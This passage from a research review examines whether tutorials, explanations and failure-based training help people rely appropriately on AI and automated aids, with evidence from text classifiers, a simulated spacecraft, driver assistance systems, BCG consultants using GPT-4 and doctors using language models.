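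The third experiment tested training combined with explanations. Everyone saw highlighted words during the test, and half had first worked through ten examples with the same kind of highlights. Lai and colleagues generated the highlights in three ways, one from the linear classifier and two from BERT, a more complex language model that was right on 91 per cent of the reviews.

Training raised accuracy with all three kinds of highlights. It accounted for 4.9 per cent of the variation in scores, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.45. The choice of highlights accounted for 13 per cent. People did best with highlights from the linear classifier, even though BERT was more accurate.

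This is good evidence that a lesson can add to a computed explanation. It also fits Mueller and colleagues' view that an algorithm's explanation is rarely useful at first and needs accompanying instruction. But the lesson consisted of computed explanations, so people may mostly have learned how to read the colours. The experiment doesn't show whether a tutorial can replace highlights, because all participants worked with them.

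It also provides little evidence about appropriate reliance. People saw the highlights but not the classifier's answer, so they had no explicit advice to accept or reject. They could often have worked out the classifier's answer by weighing the red words against the green. A lesson that taught them to do this would raise their accuracy even if they never noticed any of the classifier's mistakes.

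The ten examples came from the classifier's training reviews, and it happened to be right on all of them, so learners had no reason to look for mistakes. A classifier that is right 86 per cent of the time would make at least one mistake in about three out of four sets of ten ordinary reviews. Learners therefore got too good an impression of the classifier, the opposite of the problem with Linja's rule card for zeros.

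In the second experiment, Lai and colleagues gave everyone the same tutorial and varied the help during the test. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60 to over 70 per cent, and adding the classifier's answer made no significant further difference. An earlier study by Lai and Tan had found a similar improvement from such help with almost no training. People who accepted every answer from the classifier would have been right about 86 per cent of the time, so the main problem seems to have been that participants relied on it too little, even after the tutorial.

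### Showing people their own mistakes

To decide whether to rely on an AI, users need both a mental model of the AI and some idea of how likely they are to be right themselves. On the second point, He and colleagues tested a tutorial aimed at the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it.

The 249 participants answered logic questions of the kind found in law school admission tests. They chose one of four answers, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The experiment had two sets of six questions, with four more questions in between, and the AI was right on four of the six questions in each set.

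For half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial. After each question they saw the right answer, and if they had chosen a wrong one, they also read why it was wrong and why the right answer was right. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand because no software could produce persuasive enough explanations. Independently of the tutorial, half of the participants saw computed explanations, which highlighted the five pieces of text that had most influenced a language model trained on such questions.

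A direct comparison of the groups on the last six questions found no significant effect (p < 0.0125) of the tutorial, the highlights or their interaction on accuracy or either reliance ratio. The closest result to significance was a difference in relative AI reliance between people with and without the tutorial (p = 0.031). He and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, so they could have missed one the size of the training effect in the review experiment.

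They argue that the tutorial had effects that cancelled out. Among people who took it, those who had overestimated their score on the first six questions improved from 46 to 51 per cent correct, while those who had underestimated it fell from 73 to 55 per cent. In their view, the tutorial corrected the first group's overconfidence, but either made the second group overconfident or, by showing them the AI's mistakes, made them less willing to rely on it.

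A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. Someone who has a lucky run on six questions will probably score higher than they think and so count as an underestimator, while someone with an unlucky run will tend to count as an overestimator. On the next six questions the luck evens out, and both groups' scores move back towards the average without any learning.

Luck could easily matter this much here. The average participant answered 57 per cent of the questions in the two sets correctly. If everyone had that same chance on every question, scores over 12 questions would still have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, compared with the actual 16. The reliance ratios are even less stable, because only two pieces of advice in each set were wrong, so one person's relative self-reliance depends on at most two answers.

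If the scores of overestimators and underestimators who took no tutorial changed just as much, the tutorial wasn't the cause. The experiment included such people, but He and colleagues left them out of these before-and-after tests.

The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial made people better at judging their own scores. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But this analysis excluded everyone who had judged their first score correctly, and their errors could have grown but not shrunk.

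There is another reason to doubt the report that better self-assessment accounts for 59 per cent of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. He et al. measure self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from their estimate, so an overestimator's measured self-assessment automatically improves if their score goes up and their estimate stays the same.

The tutorial could also have made the AI seem less accurate than it was, because the AI's advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but on only a third of the others. The researchers chose in advance which advice would be wrong. They describe no pattern in the errors that a learner could have used later, so participants could learn that the AI made mistakes but not when to doubt its advice.

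The computed explanations did no better. Only 28 per cent of the people who saw them rated them helpful. Highlighting parts of a long argument doesn't show whether the conclusion follows, so readers still had to do the reasoning themselves. With the mushroom pictures, by contrast, people had something to compare.

He and colleagues conclude that tutorials should cover the strengths and weaknesses of both the AI and the user. This is sensible advice, though their results don't establish it. For example, a cook who can always tell avocado from apple should respond differently to a warning about green cubes than a user who can't.

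### Lessons about when a system fails

In 2021, Chiang and Yin came closer to Klein and Mueller's proposal. According to He and colleagues, Chiang and Yin gave participants a brief session on how a machine learning model may perform worse on data that differ from its training data, which reduced participants' overreliance on the model for such data.

The session taught a boundary condition that applies to almost any machine learning system, so people still have to recognise which cases are unusual for the one they are using. A user of the meal app may know that it performs poorly on food unlike its training data without knowing whether that data included dumplings.

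Lai and colleagues mention a more specific limit that their tutorials didn't cover. "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review only because all the hotels were in Chicago. In a review of a New York hotel, a real guest might mention Chicago as a comparison, and the classifier could wrongly count this as a sign of a fake. A rule card could explain this in two sentences, with an example review from each city.

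None of the experiments described here compared a tutorial built from a system's own failures with a computed explanation. The mushroom hunt would be a good setting for such a test. The pictures of similar mushrooms have already proved useful, so they would be a strong comparison for the tutorial. The team also looked through hundreds of the app's predictions and explanations to choose its test photographs, and writing a tutorial would require much the same work.

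In such a test, the tutorial might teach which species the app tends to confuse, and what to look for on the stem or cap when the app names one of them. The pictures would probably still help more with mistakes that follow no pattern. To check this, researchers would have to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice, and for mistakes the tutorial did and didn't cover.

### Which cases to show first

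Tutorial authors also have to decide whether to begin with the AI's successes or its failures. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one learns first, in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*. Participants checked whether people in cooking videos were following kitchen policies, with help from an AI that recognised what was happening. Some started with policies on which the AI did well, and others with policies on which it did badly.

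People who first saw the AI's strengths later relied on it too much and made significantly more errors than people who first saw its weaknesses. The second group relied more on themselves but underestimated what the AI could do. The first group had a more accurate mental model of the AI's abilities despite making more errors, which is another sign that a good mental model doesn't guarantee good decisions.

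The participants were using the system rather than taking a lesson, so a tutorial may not have the same effect. If it does, the better order depends on which mistakes do more harm. Someone who wrongly trusts a mushroom identification app may be poisoned, while someone who wrongly doubts it only misses an edible mushroom, so a tutorial for that app should probably open with failures. If a system is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, opening with failures could lead people to reject good advice and do more harm than it prevents.

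An author can also try to avoid a strong first impression of either kind. The tutorial could first state how often the system is right in normal use, then mix successes and failures from the first few cases on. In Linja's first digit experiment, mixing the cases barely affected prediction, but she didn't measure reliance.

The lesson should probably come early, whatever the order of its parts. Kulesza and colleagues found that people who started without an explanation of the radio grew more confident in their ideas about it, though those ideas hadn't improved. After a few weeks with the meal app, a user may have firm but wrong beliefs about it that a tutorial would first have to correct.

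## Training operators and drivers on automation failures

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were showing trainees the failures of automated aids years before DARPA's explainable AI programme began. In the experiments below, people used an aid for hours while doing other work, and could check its output with some effort.

### A simulated spacecraft

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other values within limits by itself, but valves leak or block and sensors break. When this happens, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the repair steps, which the operator carries out.

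The aid can miss a fault and raise no alarm, or it can raise an alarm but name the wrong fault. An operator who does not notice a missed fault makes an omission error, and one who carries out the wrong repair makes a commission error. Both errors are forms of overreliance.

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and came back another day to learn to use the aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid caught all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. Feedback after each practice unit made sure the second group knew about both misses.

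The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled 11 of them correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The students also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

Readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers could see exactly what each student had checked. They measured checking in two ways:

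- When there was no alarm, they counted clicks per minute over the two minutes before each fault.
- After an alarm, they worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis, and calculated the share of these that the student looked at before ordering the repair.

| | Only heard that the aid might fail | Also met missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
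| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after an alarm | about 60% | about 60% |
| Carried out the wrong repair | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had seen the system miss faults in training watched it more closely and were far more likely to catch the first fault it missed afterwards. The groups were tiny, so 80 and 18 per cent probably mean 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, but the difference was statistically significant.

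By the second missed fault, the other students had caught up. They had learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in practice. The training therefore helped almost entirely by protecting people from the first failure. That protection matters far more when a missed fault can kill the crew than when it only means a few minutes of repairs.

The training did not reduce commission errors. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who accepted it, so checking mattered. But about one in five of those who accepted it had checked every reading needed to prove it wrong, which suggests that some trainees also need practice in interpreting what they find.

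### Learning about one kind of failure

In a 2006 experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed faults. According to Bahner and colleagues, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur. But they didn't look at the system any more often when there was no alarm.

| Failures met in practice | Checking when there is no alarm | Checking a diagnosis |
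|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | More | No change |
| False diagnoses | No change | More |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish between the parts of an aid and don't stop trusting all of it because one part has failed. This is sensible if the other parts are reliable. If they aren't, training has to include failures of every main function.

A later experiment with 45 people supports this. Participants practised for three and a half hours with an aid that worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they took a three-hour test in which both kinds of failure occurred. Those whose aid had missed faults during practice were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Because of their training, the groups started the test with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared as they worked.

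A tutorial for the fictional meal app could have the same problem. The app misses the oil in a dressing, which resembles a missed fault, and mistakes apple for avocado, which resembles a false diagnosis. A user who has practised only with dressings might learn to doubt the answer "no" but keep accepting every "yes". The comparison is loose because the app has one function rather than two, but the tutorial's author can easily avoid the risk by including both kinds of mistake.

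Failures generally affect people more than successes do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures changed trust and checking more than good experiences did. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reached a similar conclusion from two further experiments.

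The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is much more pessimistic about training. It concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency behind omission and commission errors, and that experts have it as well as novices. The spacecraft results are consistent with this. Training reduced one kind of error on one occasion, which is useful, but about a fifth of the students who had encountered missed faults in training still overlooked one, and about three quarters of all the students carried out the wrong repair.

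### Hearing about a failure and meeting one

Every student in the spacecraft experiment had heard that the aid might fail, so the difference between the groups came from experiencing the failures. This may be because someone who has seen the aid miss two faults in ten has some idea of how often misses happen and what they look like, and has practised recovering from one. A warning that failures "may occur" provides neither that knowledge nor the practice.

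The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons matters, because the warning was too vague. A fairer comparison would give one group the same information in words, such as that the aid misses about one fault in five and that the only sign may be a slow fall in pressure. If this group did as well as the people who experienced the misses, a specific warning could replace an hour of practice.

Some evidence suggests that specific information does help. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for underwater mines with an automated detector that sometimes raised false alarms. Those who knew its false alarm rate trusted it more than those who didn't. They were also about equally ready to report a mine whether the detector raised few false alarms or many, while uninformed people's readiness changed with the false alarm rate. But knowing the rate didn't make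 up for a detector that raised many false alarms. People using one were worse at telling mines from other objects than they were later in the session without a detector, though by then they had had more practice.

Telling people why an aid makes mistakes seems to raise their trust in it. Dzindolet and colleagues found this in 2003 with an aid for detecting military targets, according to *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020). Without an explanation, a mistake can look like a sign that the aid is useless rather than an exception. The extra trust is good only if people trusted the aid too little before.

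Chavaillaz and colleagues tested whether such a reason also improves decisions. They had 120 psychology students look for guns and knives in 256 X-ray images of luggage. An automated system drew a red frame around anything it identified as a weapon, and was right on either 72 or 91 per cent of the images. All the students knew that the system could be wrong, and half also read that it may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look similar.

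The students who read this took longer to answer and were no better at finding weapons. One likely reason is that knowing the system mistakes pens for knives doesn't help a screener judge whether the object in the frame is a pen. The explanation was also misleading for half of the students, because the researchers had chosen false alarms for them in which the framed object looked nothing like a weapon. All the students had also practised on 32 images with feedback, from which they may already have learned what they needed.

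Even the wording of a warning can affect how people respond to an automated aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which some people read that an aid was right about 80 per cent of the time and others read that it failed 20 per cent of the time. People who read the positive version were less inclined to accept the aid's all-clear, but the wording had no effect on overall performance.

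### What drivers know about their cars

Many new cars have adaptive cruise control, which accelerates and brakes, and lane keeping assist, which steers. Together they do the physical work of driving, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Overreliance therefore means looking away for too long or taking over too late.

DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, questions the usual training method, which is to give drivers a list of the systems' limits. Although 72 per cent of drivers in a 2008 survey by Jenness and colleagues were unaware of the limits of their own cruise control, the studies DeGuzman reviews have conflicting results on whether knowing the limits makes people drive more safely.

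Several results favour teaching the limits:

- Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015) found that drivers who knew of a specific limit, such as that the cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles, took over sooner when they encountered it in a simulator.
- Körber and colleagues (2018) played down the limits in one version of their training. Drivers who received this version trusted the automation more and took over later when a stationary vehicle blocked the road.
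- Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) compared three groups in a simulator. People who had received training based on an owner's manual took over fastest, followed by people who had owned such a car for six months, and then by people with neither training nor experience.

The strongest evidence that training can fall short comes from a test-track study with a real car. Victor and colleagues (2018) taught drivers about the car's limits in a classroom and reminded them during the drive to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. When an inflatable car blocked the lane, 30 per cent of the drivers still failed to take over in time. Many of them said afterwards that they had expected their car to cope.

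Drivers also have to remember the automation's limits, and Beggiato and colleagues (2015) found that people forget limits they don't experience. DeGuzman's questionnaire had 51 items about cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, taken partly from owner's manuals, and a driver would have to recall the right one within a second or two. In *What Do We Tell Drivers*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) draw on airline pilot training to propose what drivers should know. DeGuzman describes their minimum as 26 topics on the automation, the driver's own weaknesses and the driving task. Pilots can learn this much because their job requires it, but drivers don't have to take a course before using cruise control.

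Changing the format of the training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Singer and Jenness (2020) taught drivers the same material with a manual, a video or a demonstration on the road, and found no clear difference in what they learned about the system's limits. The drivers who had the demonstration then spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. Experience with a system therefore doesn't automatically make people more careful. The spacecraft students became more vigilant after they encountered failures, but a smooth demonstration may mainly show people that they can relax.

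Explaining the technology did no better. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) told drivers how the car's sensors worked and how far they reached, but this didn't improve their decisions about when to take over. The lesson on image classifiers in the mushroom experiment didn't help either.

### Limits or responsibility

DeGuzman's alternative is to tell drivers that they are always responsible for the car, that the systems are fallible, and that they shouldn't expect the car to avoid a collision for them. This responsibility-focused training leaves out the long list of system limits. She developed and tested it in three studies.

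The first was an online survey of drivers in the United States and Canada, run from April 2020 to January 2021. After screening, it included 102 people who owned a car with at least one of the systems and 262 who had never used either. They answered the questionnaire about the systems' abilities and limits and rated their trust. In an optional second part, 43 owners and 150 non-owners said how likely they would be to do other things while driving with the systems on.

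Among non-owners, knowledge predicted trust, and trust predicted willingness to do other things at the wheel. Among owners, trust still predicted this willingness, but knowledge had no significant effect on either. Perhaps owners judge the systems by how their own car has behaved, so facts from a manual make little difference. But the second part of the survey could easily have missed an effect among owners. A study of 43 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it is about 0.42 or stronger, compared with about 0.23 for 150 people.

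The second study compared two training videos online, one about limits and one about responsibility. Participants also watched dashcam clips, some of which showed situations where a driver would need to take over. DeGuzman scored their responses with two measures from signal detection theory, which Chavaillaz and colleagues also used. Applied to takeovers, they are:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
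- bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of clips needing a takeover in which the driver would take over, *F* is the same share for clips that don't need one, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The invented figures below show why both measures are needed.

| | Takes over when necessary (*H*) | Takes over when unnecessary (*F*) | Sensitivity | Bias |
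|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| After a lesson that only teaches caution | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After a lesson that improves judgement | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

Both lessons raise the share of necessary takeovers that drivers make to 80 per cent, so a test with only dangerous clips would give them the same score. Sensitivity rises only when the driver gets better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

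DeGuzman found few differences between the videos. The significant numerical differences pointed to drawbacks of teaching the limits. Her interviews suggested that hearing about the limits can also make people who have never used these systems less interested in trying them. Some of Linja's students likewise said her Tesla lesson had made them less likely to buy such a car.

The third study measured behaviour in a driving simulator. Participants drove with both systems on and a second task to distract them, while an attention monitor reminded them to look at the road. One group had no training, one learned about the systems' limits and one learned about the driver's responsibility. Even with the monitor, responsibility training led drivers to take fewer long glances at the second task, with three seconds as the threshold, and to take over sooner when a conflict with other traffic was developing.

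The training on limits had no such benefit. The responsibility training may not have been much better, though, because one of two lessons with similar effects can reach statistical significance while the other does not. DeGuzman calls the support for her approach preliminary.

The result is still a problem for the view that people must know a system's boundary conditions to rely on it appropriately, because these drivers relied less on the automation after a lesson that left out most of the boundaries. But a video that lists many limits is not much like a cognitive tutorial such as Linja's, which has four rules and practice questions. DeGuzman's results are evidence against teaching long lists of limits, and nobody has yet compared her responsibility video with a few well-practised rules.

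The responsibility message also suits driving unusually well. A driver should watch the road all the time, so "always pay attention" is correct whatever the car is doing. The equivalent advice for the meal app would be to check every plate, which would remove most of the reason to use it. People who use AI advice case by case need to know when to check it, and they can't learn that from a general reminder of their responsibility.

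The two approaches could work together. When Zheng and colleagues (2023) added information about the driver's role to training that covered the limits of cruise control, drivers used the cruise control more. This may have reduced underreliance, though the additional use was not necessarily appropriate.

### How owners learn

Most owners learn about these systems by using them and by reading the manual, according to three surveys that DeGuzman cites. All 102 owners in her own survey had used at least one learning method, and 46 had used three or more. Yet she found that owners didn't know more about the systems than non-owners did. The comparison is not exact, because owners answered questions about their own car and non-owners about such systems in general.

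Using a system makes people more confident, as it did for listeners in Kulesza and colleagues' internet radio study. Carney and colleagues followed new car owners for six months. The owners became significantly more confident that they knew the limits of their cruise control, but the rise in their actual scores was only marginally significant.

Experience with the systems has mixed effects on driving. In one road study, experienced users spent more time looking at a second task than new users did. In another, experienced users took over sooner when something affected the cruise control. Both could be true of the same driver, who may watch the car less because they know it better.

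Surveys can measure what hundreds of owners know, but people may not do what they say they would. When DeGuzman asked how likely people were to do other things while driving, some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. Interviews reveal effects that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, such as the loss of interest after the limits video, but they have too few participants to show how common those effects are. Simulators record what drivers actually do and let researchers stage the same dangerous event for everyone. However, a simulator crash can't hurt anyone, and participants who come to a laboratory to test driver assistance probably expect something to go wrong.

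Hungund, McDonough and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers' Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*, had 65 people drive with adaptive cruise control in simulators at two sites. To connect knowledge with behaviour, they used machine learning to find which measures best predicted what a driver knew about the system. Eye movements featured prominently in the useful models, and measures of confidence and acceptance were also strong predictors. Braking and steering were much less predictive, except when drivers had to take over control.

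Hungund and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers prioritize eye movements when they can't measure everything. Eye movements are a reasonable measure of whether drivers understand their role, but a risky measure of whether they know the system's limits. DeGuzman's responsibility training changed where people looked without teaching them a long list of limits, so a driver who watches the road carefully may still not know that the car doesn't respond to stationary vehicles.

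### Automation that keeps changing

The spacecraft aid failed on a schedule set by the researchers, and a cruise control's limits result from its design, so an owner's manual can list them. A machine learning system's mistakes, however, may depend on details of a photograph that nobody would think to list, and they can change whenever developers retrain the system.

The contrast is smaller for modern cars. DeGuzman notes that many cruise controls can now slow to a stop in heavy traffic, so a driver who learned the limits of an older system may be wrong about a new one. The owners in her survey also had cars from 21 manufacturers, whose systems differ. Lists of limits therefore go out of date even without machine learning.

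Practice with failures may stay more useful than a list after such changes. The spacecraft students couldn't predict the next miss from the two they saw. They learned only that the aid could miss a fault, so they looked at the readings more often. That lesson remains useful after an update as long as the new version still misses some faults. If the update makes misses much rarer, people will do some unnecessary checking, but they won't look for a mistake that no longer exists while ignoring a new one.

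However, such practice helps only people who can check the output. The students had spent four hours learning to find faults without the aid, and could call up every reading they needed to do so. A meal app user who has only the photograph could become just as suspicious but would have no way to check the app's output.

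## Trials with professionals who use language models

The spacecraft aid only diagnosed faults, and a cruise control only manages a car's speed, so an instructor can list many of the ways each one fails. A large language model such as GPT-4, which writes text in response to written instructions, can be used for many different tasks. A consultant might use it in one morning to name a shoe, summarise an interview and work out why a company's sales fell. If only the sales analysis is wrong, the consultant may have no reason to suspect the error.

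*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) calls this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of the frontier, so that using AI helps with one and does harm on the other. The article reports a 2023 experiment that also tested a short training session.

### Half an hour of training

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half did creative work, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and writing the press release. The other half read interview notes and a spreadsheet about a fictional company with three brands, then chose which brand the company should invest in. This problem had one right answer, and its designers made it complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

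For each kind of work, a random third of the consultants had no AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. BCG staff describe the training in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). Consultants heard how best to use GPT-4, saw the advice applied to a sample task, and tried it on a task they had just done by hand. The trainers also showed those in the problem-solving half an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and cautioned them against relying heavily on it for such tasks.

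| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a brand** | | | |
| Right answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| **Creative work** | | | |
| Quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Average time | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

The trained consultants chose the right brand less often than the untrained ones, by 11 points. A simple test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the gap could be chance. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 23 points worse to 1 point better, so any benefit from the training was probably small.

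According to Candelon and colleagues, many consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer at face value. The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how many people it misled. Without AI, 84 per cent found the right answer. If GPT-4 corrected nobody who would have been wrong without it, it misled 13 of every 84 people who would have been right in the untrained group (about 15 per cent) and 24 of every 84 in the trained group (about 29 per cent). If it did correct some people, it must have misled more than this.

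On the creative work, training raised quality by 0.18 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The training may have made people use GPT-4 more effectively or more willingly, which improved their work on tasks GPT-4 did well but worsened it on tasks GPT-4 did badly. Both groups with GPT-4 also wrote more coherent answers about the brands than the group without it, so a manager reading their memos would have found the mistakes harder to spot.

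The result counts against the idea that people only need to know a system's limits. The consultants had just heard that GPT-4 was unreliable for the kind of task they were about to do, so they had no time to forget the warning and didn't have to work out when it applied. Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The practice session could have had this effect if GPT-4 did well in it, much as a smooth demonstration on the road led drivers to take their hands off the wheel.

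The training also taught consultants both how to get more out of GPT-4 and why not to rely on it, though the two messages conflict. A better test would teach one group only how to use GPT-4 and another only how it fails. If the first group did worse than untrained consultants and the second did better, the failures would be worth teaching after all.

GPT-4's rationales for its wrong answers were also persuasive. Many participants told the researchers informally that they had found its rationale very convincing, although the model had generated it after the recommendation. Consultants who are warned that GPT-4 can be wrong still don't know from the warning which sentence in a convincing argument to check.

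### From a few answers to a whole model

People who see a language model answer a question correctly or incorrectly also have to judge how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people making this judgement for their paper *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large sets of test questions for language models.

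Software could predict these judgements, so people seem to generalise in consistent ways. One likely reason is that they treat the model like a person. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add, so an employer who has seen them solve one doesn't test their addition. That inference can fail with a language model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that some models could generate ideas well but had trouble with basic mathematics.

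Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes are costly. This sounds paradoxical, but a small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a right answer from the model earns the user *g* points, a wrong one costs *c* points, and doing the work without the model earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the model is right, using it pays when:

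*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*g* + *c*)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 20, the user should be more than 95 per cent sure before using the model. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions. The user has seen the weaker model make silly mistakes and gives it only the simplest questions. The user has seen the stronger model answer some hard questions well and gives it many more.

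| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Would be right, out of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Questions the user gives it | 20 | 70 |
| Right answers to those | 20 | 65 |
| Score if a mistake costs 20 points | 20 | −35 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 20 | 60 |

The stronger model is right on 93 per cent of the questions it is given, just below the 95 per cent the user needs. This shortfall makes it the worse choice when mistakes are serious, but it is much the better choice when they are minor.

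BCG's consultants seem to have trusted GPT-4 too much on the task about brands, but those doing creative work may have trusted it too little. For every 10 per cent that a final answer diverged from GPT-4's draft, its author ranked about 17 percentile points lower for quality. This is only a correlation, and people who rewrote more may have differed in other ways. But if changing the draft did lower the quality, teaching consultants to be more cautious about GPT-4 in general would have made the creative work worse.

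Learners generalise from each example in a tutorial to cases it doesn't show. A consultant who sees GPT-4 fail at a logic puzzle may conclude that it is bad at puzzles and still trust it with a spreadsheet. Since people's generalisations are predictable, software could estimate what learners would conclude from each possible example, and the tutorial author could keep the examples that lead to correct conclusions. Data on how people generalise might also improve the simple model of the learner in Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm.

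### Doctors who were already trained

Researchers in Pakistan have run trials with doctors who had taken courses on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran from June to August 2025. The trial compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations from a language model with doctors who received only correct ones. The doctors could choose whether to use the model. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies a version of ChatGPT.

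Both groups consisted of trained doctors, so the trial can show how much harm wrong advice does to people who have had a course, but not whether the course reduced that harm. To find this out, researchers need two more groups, of untrained doctors with and without wrong advice. They could then calculate:

benefit of training = fall in score among untrained doctors − fall in score among trained doctors

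To tell whether the course protects doctors from wrong advice, trained doctors must be compared with untrained doctors who receive the same advice. For example, wrong advice might lower trained doctors' scores from 80 to 70. If untrained doctors' scores would have fallen from 80 to 60, the course halved the damage. If they would also have fallen to 70, the course had no effect, and if they would have fallen only to 75, the course increased the damage. The consultant experiment makes it hard to rule out that the course increased the damage.

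An earlier trial with 60 doctors also did not test the effect of training, because all of them took it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* presents the trial as a response to uncertainty about whether training improves diagnostic reasoning when doctors have a language model. According to its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial compared trained doctors who had ChatGPT-4o and standard resources with trained doctors who had only the standard resources. The result can help a hospital decide whether to give trained staff access to the model, but not whether to pay for the training.

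The course lasted at least ten hours, about twenty times as long as the consultants' session. It covered how to use ChatGPT-4o, how to write instructions for it and how to evaluate its output. The third topic is relevant to reliance. The trial would have been a valuable test of the course if it had included an untrained group. Researchers could have offered those doctors the same course afterward.

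Comparing separate trials is a weaker way to measure the effect of training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. It contrasts this with recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also have AI-literacy training or use the model in a collaborative workflow. Such trials can differ in their doctors, cases and models as well as in training, and any of these differences could explain the larger benefit.

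Higher diagnostic scores wouldn't settle the question of reliance either, because doctors who learn to write better instructions may simply get more correct advice.

### A tutorial for one job

None of these courses was a cognitive tutorial. The consultants' session came closest because it included an example of failure, a warning and some practice. But it had only one such example instead of a set of contrasting cases, and participants practiced using GPT-4 rather than predicting when it would be wrong.

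Mozannar and colleagues used software to build a lesson on exam questions from GPT-3.5's mistakes. The lesson didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the model's answers often included warnings already. This result is therefore weak evidence about what a human author could achieve with a different model and a harder kind of mistake.

A tutorial author could make the problem manageable by writing about one job instead of the whole model. BCG would be a good place to start, because it screens job applicants with some forms of the experiment's tasks and presumably knows what a good answer looks like. The author could run the model many times on such tasks and look for a pattern in its mistakes.

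Candelon and colleagues report that models of that generation had more trouble weighing subtle evidence from both words and numbers. A hypothetical rule card might read, "When the spreadsheet favours one brand and the interviews favour another, the model usually follows the spreadsheet." Two cases could have the same figures, but in one a manager mentions that last year's sales came from a single large order. The learner would predict the model's choice in each case, decide which brand to recommend, and then see both answers.

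Such a card is harder to write for a language model than Linja's card for zeros. The digit classifier always gives the same image the same label, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of the request. Consultants could solve the brand problem by getting GPT-4 to reason through it more carefully, so the boundary of what GPT-4 could do depended partly on what they typed. The card would have to include the wording its author used, and the failure rate it gives might be wrong for someone who worded the request differently.

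Covering a whole workflow this way would take a long time. The creative half of the experiment alone had 18 tasks. At two rules per task, an author would need 36 rules, which would take 54 weeks at Linja's pace of four rules in six weeks. Her pace may be a poor guide, since she had to learn about a car from social media, but even half that time would be a problem if the model kept changing.

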